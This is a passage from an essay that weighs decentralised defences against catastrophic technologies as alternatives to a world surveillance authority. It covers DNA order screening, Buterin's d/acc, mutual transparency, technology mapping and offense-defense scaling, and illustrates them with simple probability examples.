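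*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on the problem. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened and 90 per cent of those passed the tests, 72 per cent of all suppliers could recognise a dangerous order. So even if the industry meets these targets, screening will be one useful barrier among several and far from sufficient alone.

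Companies make the barrier stronger when they report the orders they refuse, because a report gives the police a suspect they might otherwise never have found. A company that refuses quietly protects only itself. Monrad and colleagues want better ways to pass such warnings to the authorities, and have started a programme on other chokepoints, such as laboratories that do experiments for hire. They also admit that technical change could make screening less reliable than they had hoped.

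A dispersed system can leave important work undone because nobody is responsible for it. Monrad and colleagues write that several crucial parts of their strategy have no dedicated owner. A central authority could assign someone, but the confusion over Major Hasan's messages suggests that offices within one government also assume that somebody else is in charge.

### Does screening need every country?

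An order that one country forbids may be legal in another. If complete protection requires every supplier to screen orders, somebody has to deal with any country that refuses to make its suppliers do so, and that seems to require a world authority again, though one with narrower powers.

Mehta and Hopkins expect screening standards to spread between countries largely through trade. American buyers make around 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and a foreign supplier that wants their business has to meet American standards. They estimate that rules covering the whole American market might reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. China has no national rule, yet the large Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke have joined the consortium.

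Covering half of the orders doesn't remove half of the danger, however, because attackers don't choose suppliers at random. A company that sells only to local customers in a country without rules loses nothing by ignoring the American ones. Foreign governments may also object. Under the new policy, screening tools report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and China might not want its suppliers to pass customers' names to American police.

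Financial pressure can change national laws without a world authority, though it does not always work. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of about 40 members founded in 1989, sets rules against money laundering. It has no police, but it publishes a blacklist of countries that fail to comply, and banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with them. Most governments have changed their laws to stay off the list, but North Korea has been on it for more than a decade and has not complied.

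A similar club for DNA would not be a singleton, because it would have no army and no power to tax, and members could leave. For one product, though, it would try to make the same rule apply everywhere, as a singleton would. This resemblance is worrying only if the club needs every country to join. If a single successful order is enough to cause a catastrophe, members may consider sabotage or force against a country that refuses. They can more easily tolerate a gap when screening is one of several strong barriers, since a plotter who finds a lax supplier abroad still has to import the material and succeed at everything else.

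### Building defences that nobody controls

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, named a broader strategy "d/acc" in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defence and decentralisation. Like Bostrom's differential technological development, it favours protective technologies over dangerous ones, rather than speeding up all invention. Buterin adds that the protection should not depend on a central power. He points to Switzerland, where mountains made invasion hard and helped local self-government survive.

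His examples of protection against pandemics include cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines. An air filter protects everyone in a room without anyone having to decide who is dangerous. Cleaner air can end an outbreak without preventing every infection. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air prevents 70 per cent of infections, each person infects only 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. Two independent measures that each prevented 45 per cent would have about the same effect.

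This is an advantage over policing, which has to catch the plotter before the release. But a disease as contagious as measles would require measures that prevent more than 90 per cent of infections, and few buildings have suitable filters. A landlord who installs them pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never enter the building. Governments would probably need building codes or subsidies, which are ordinary powers that many states could use separately.

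Buterin's update, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), makes a larger concession to central control. He suggests making companies and users legally liable for harm done with AI. If that were not enough, he would accept a "soft pause" that cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would cover all the chips or none, so the bodies could not switch off their rivals' machines and keep their own running.

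That design gives its holders the power to stop everyone but very little power to command anyone, so it is much less attractive to a would-be dictator than the surveillance system in Bostrom's Panopticon. It still requires worldwide control over chip production. Even a leading advocate of decentralisation holds in reserve a central way to halt the technology he thinks might overwhelm the defences.

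### Letting citizens watch the authorities

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that cameras will spread regardless of the law, and asks who will see the pictures. He imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one, the pictures go only to police headquarters. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters.

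Mutual transparency is meant to prevent abuse by the authorities, which Bostrom's scheme relies largely on internal overseers to do. Some evidence suggests that it works. When a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, the police first reported a "medical incident". But a 17-year-old bystander had filmed the killing on her phone, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in a 2008 article that seeing the same things doesn't make people equal. If you and a police officer demand each other's identity cards, only the officer can make an arrest. Schneier is right about the encounter, but the Minneapolis jury had power over the officer and could use the video. Transparency helps when somebody independent can act on what citizens see. Pettit would add that people must be able to rely on this rather than just hope that a court will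 listen. People can rely on it more easily when there are many states and a foreign press. Under a singleton, citizens could watch the rulers only as long as the rulers allowed it.

Brin's approach has a more specific problem with weapons. If everyone could look into a laboratory that handled deadly pathogens, so could Bostrom's 8,000 would-be destroyers. Monrad and colleagues want some secrecy about screening, so that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Citizens could still see who approved a project, who entered the building and whether inspectors came, without seeing anyone's methods. That would have exposed some of the failures at Fort Detrick and made the Soviet programme harder to hide.

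### Looking into the urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing blindly from an urn. The astronomer Milan M. Ćirković replies in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that people could look inside first. He wants researchers to map how technologies depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that governments can see in advance which branches lead to dangerous capabilities. He argues that a driver who knows nothing about engines may think a broken car is hopeless, but a mechanic knows how the parts fit together and where to look.

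The mechanic has repaired many cars, though, and nobody has seen a civilization destroy itself with a new technology. Ćirković also defends the project by listing confident predictions that failed, such as John von Neumann's conclusion in 1949 that computers were near their limits. These mistakes also weaken his case, because if the best experts of the day could not see the next branch, their map would have left it out. A detailed map would also help attackers, so parts of it would have to stay secret.

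A partial map could still help. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, because immune systems might fail to recognise them. Some of the scientists had been working towards making such organisms. The group thought the technology was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody create the bacteria. Their warning is close to what Ćirković has in mind and did not require a world government, but one warning doesn't show that scientists will notice every such danger in time.

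His other proposal concerns the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use a black ball. Membership in this group can change, and he argues that totalitarianism often turns people into members. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

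He sees a danger of a vicious circle, in which surveillance meant to stop the residual becomes oppressive and the oppression creates more people who want to destroy everything. In the earlier example, if oppression doubled the number of attackers to 16,000, the highest tolerable miss rate would fall from 1.3 to about 0.7 in 100,000, so the system would have to become twice as accurate to offset the attackers it had created.

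A novel is weak evidence for how large this effect is. Aum Shinrikyo grew up in a democracy, although its beliefs might count as totalitarian in Ćirković's broad sense, which includes ideologies as well as regimes. Deradicalisation would also achieve little if Bostrom is right that the risk depends only weakly on the number of willing attackers. Ćirković answers that an attack probably needs a minimum number of people who can coordinate. If it takes five, halving the number of willing people cuts the number of possible teams of five by about 97 per cent. That would be a large gain if teams formed at random, but sects recruit and train their members. A weapon that one person could use would also remove the gain.

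### Why attackers don't always have the advantage

The main objection to all of these ideas is that a defender must cover every route, because an attacker needs only one. Supporters of a monopoly over advanced AI rely on the same argument.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. They found that in some conflicts, extra investment first helps the attacker and then the defender. An invasion across a long border is one example. When both armies are small, most of the border is empty and the attacker can walk through a gap. As both armies grow, the defender can eventually hold the whole border.

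Software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and each side, working independently, has the same chance of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. If p is the chance of finding a flaw, the attacker has at least one usable flaw with probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable one |
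|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 1 per cent |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into searching for flaws, at first the attackers mostly find ones the defenders have missed. Later, the defenders find nearly every flaw the attackers could use. An attacker still needs only one, but the number of flaws is limited and the defenders can fix them. AI that makes both sides better at searching might therefore increase the danger for a while and then reduce it.

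The result depends on how many routes there are and whether they stay closed. If there were 1,000 flaws instead of ten, and each side found 99 per cent of them, the attacker would almost certainly have one that the defender had missed. New code also introduces new flaws, and the owners of power grids may not install the repairs. The model also gives no reason to think that the dangerous middle period would be short, and a civilization has to survive that period to benefit from what comes later.

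### Which technologies favour which side

Defence works best when one solution protects everybody and is easy to copy. Encryption is the clearest example, because each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys but adds almost no work for the defender. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion keys a second would take about ten billion billion years. Repaired software can also reach millions of machines with very little effort. Defence also has an advantage when the attacker needs something scarce, such as enriched uranium, or when an attack develops slowly enough for people to respond.

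Attackers have the greatest advantage when each target needs its own expensive protection and they can choose which one to attack. A country defending against nuclear missiles has to protect every city, while its opponent can add missiles or send a bomb by ship. Weapons that spread by themselves also favour the attacker, because a small release can do damage everywhere.

Pathogens have features of both kinds. They multiply, and a vaccine against one may do nothing against the next. But they usually have to pass from person to person, and air filters or good masks can work against a disease nobody has seen before. Investment could shift this balance considerably. By improving the air in most buildings, a government would close many of the openings that it would leave attackers if it only prepared one vaccine at a time.

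### One weapon without a defence

Defending against most weapons is not enough if one cheap weapon that could devastate civilization has no defence. Suppose technology produces ten easy ways to devastate civilization, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of having an effective defence. The chance that all ten have one is about 35 per cent, and with 20 such weapons it falls to about 12 per cent.

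A weapon without a defence may still have a chokepoint, as nuclear bombs do. If controlling such chokepoints could keep half of the undefendable weapons in the example from attackers, the chance of being safe from all ten would rise from 35 to about 60 per cent.

If there were no defence against a weapon that anyone could make from common materials, d/acc would fail against it, even if it had worked against other threats. Mutual transparency might expose some plotters, and having fewer people willing to use the weapon would delay an attack. After that, the world would have to either live with repeated attacks or attempt the universal policing that Bostrom describes.

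The dispersed measures are worth having whether or not such a weapon is possible, because filters, screened DNA and repaired software would also reduce the number of attacks a world authority had to stop. They don't require anyone to decide now whether to create that authority, but they may not give enough warning to create it later. If mirror bacteria became easy to make, for example, a promise among a few dozen scientists would no longer protect anybody.
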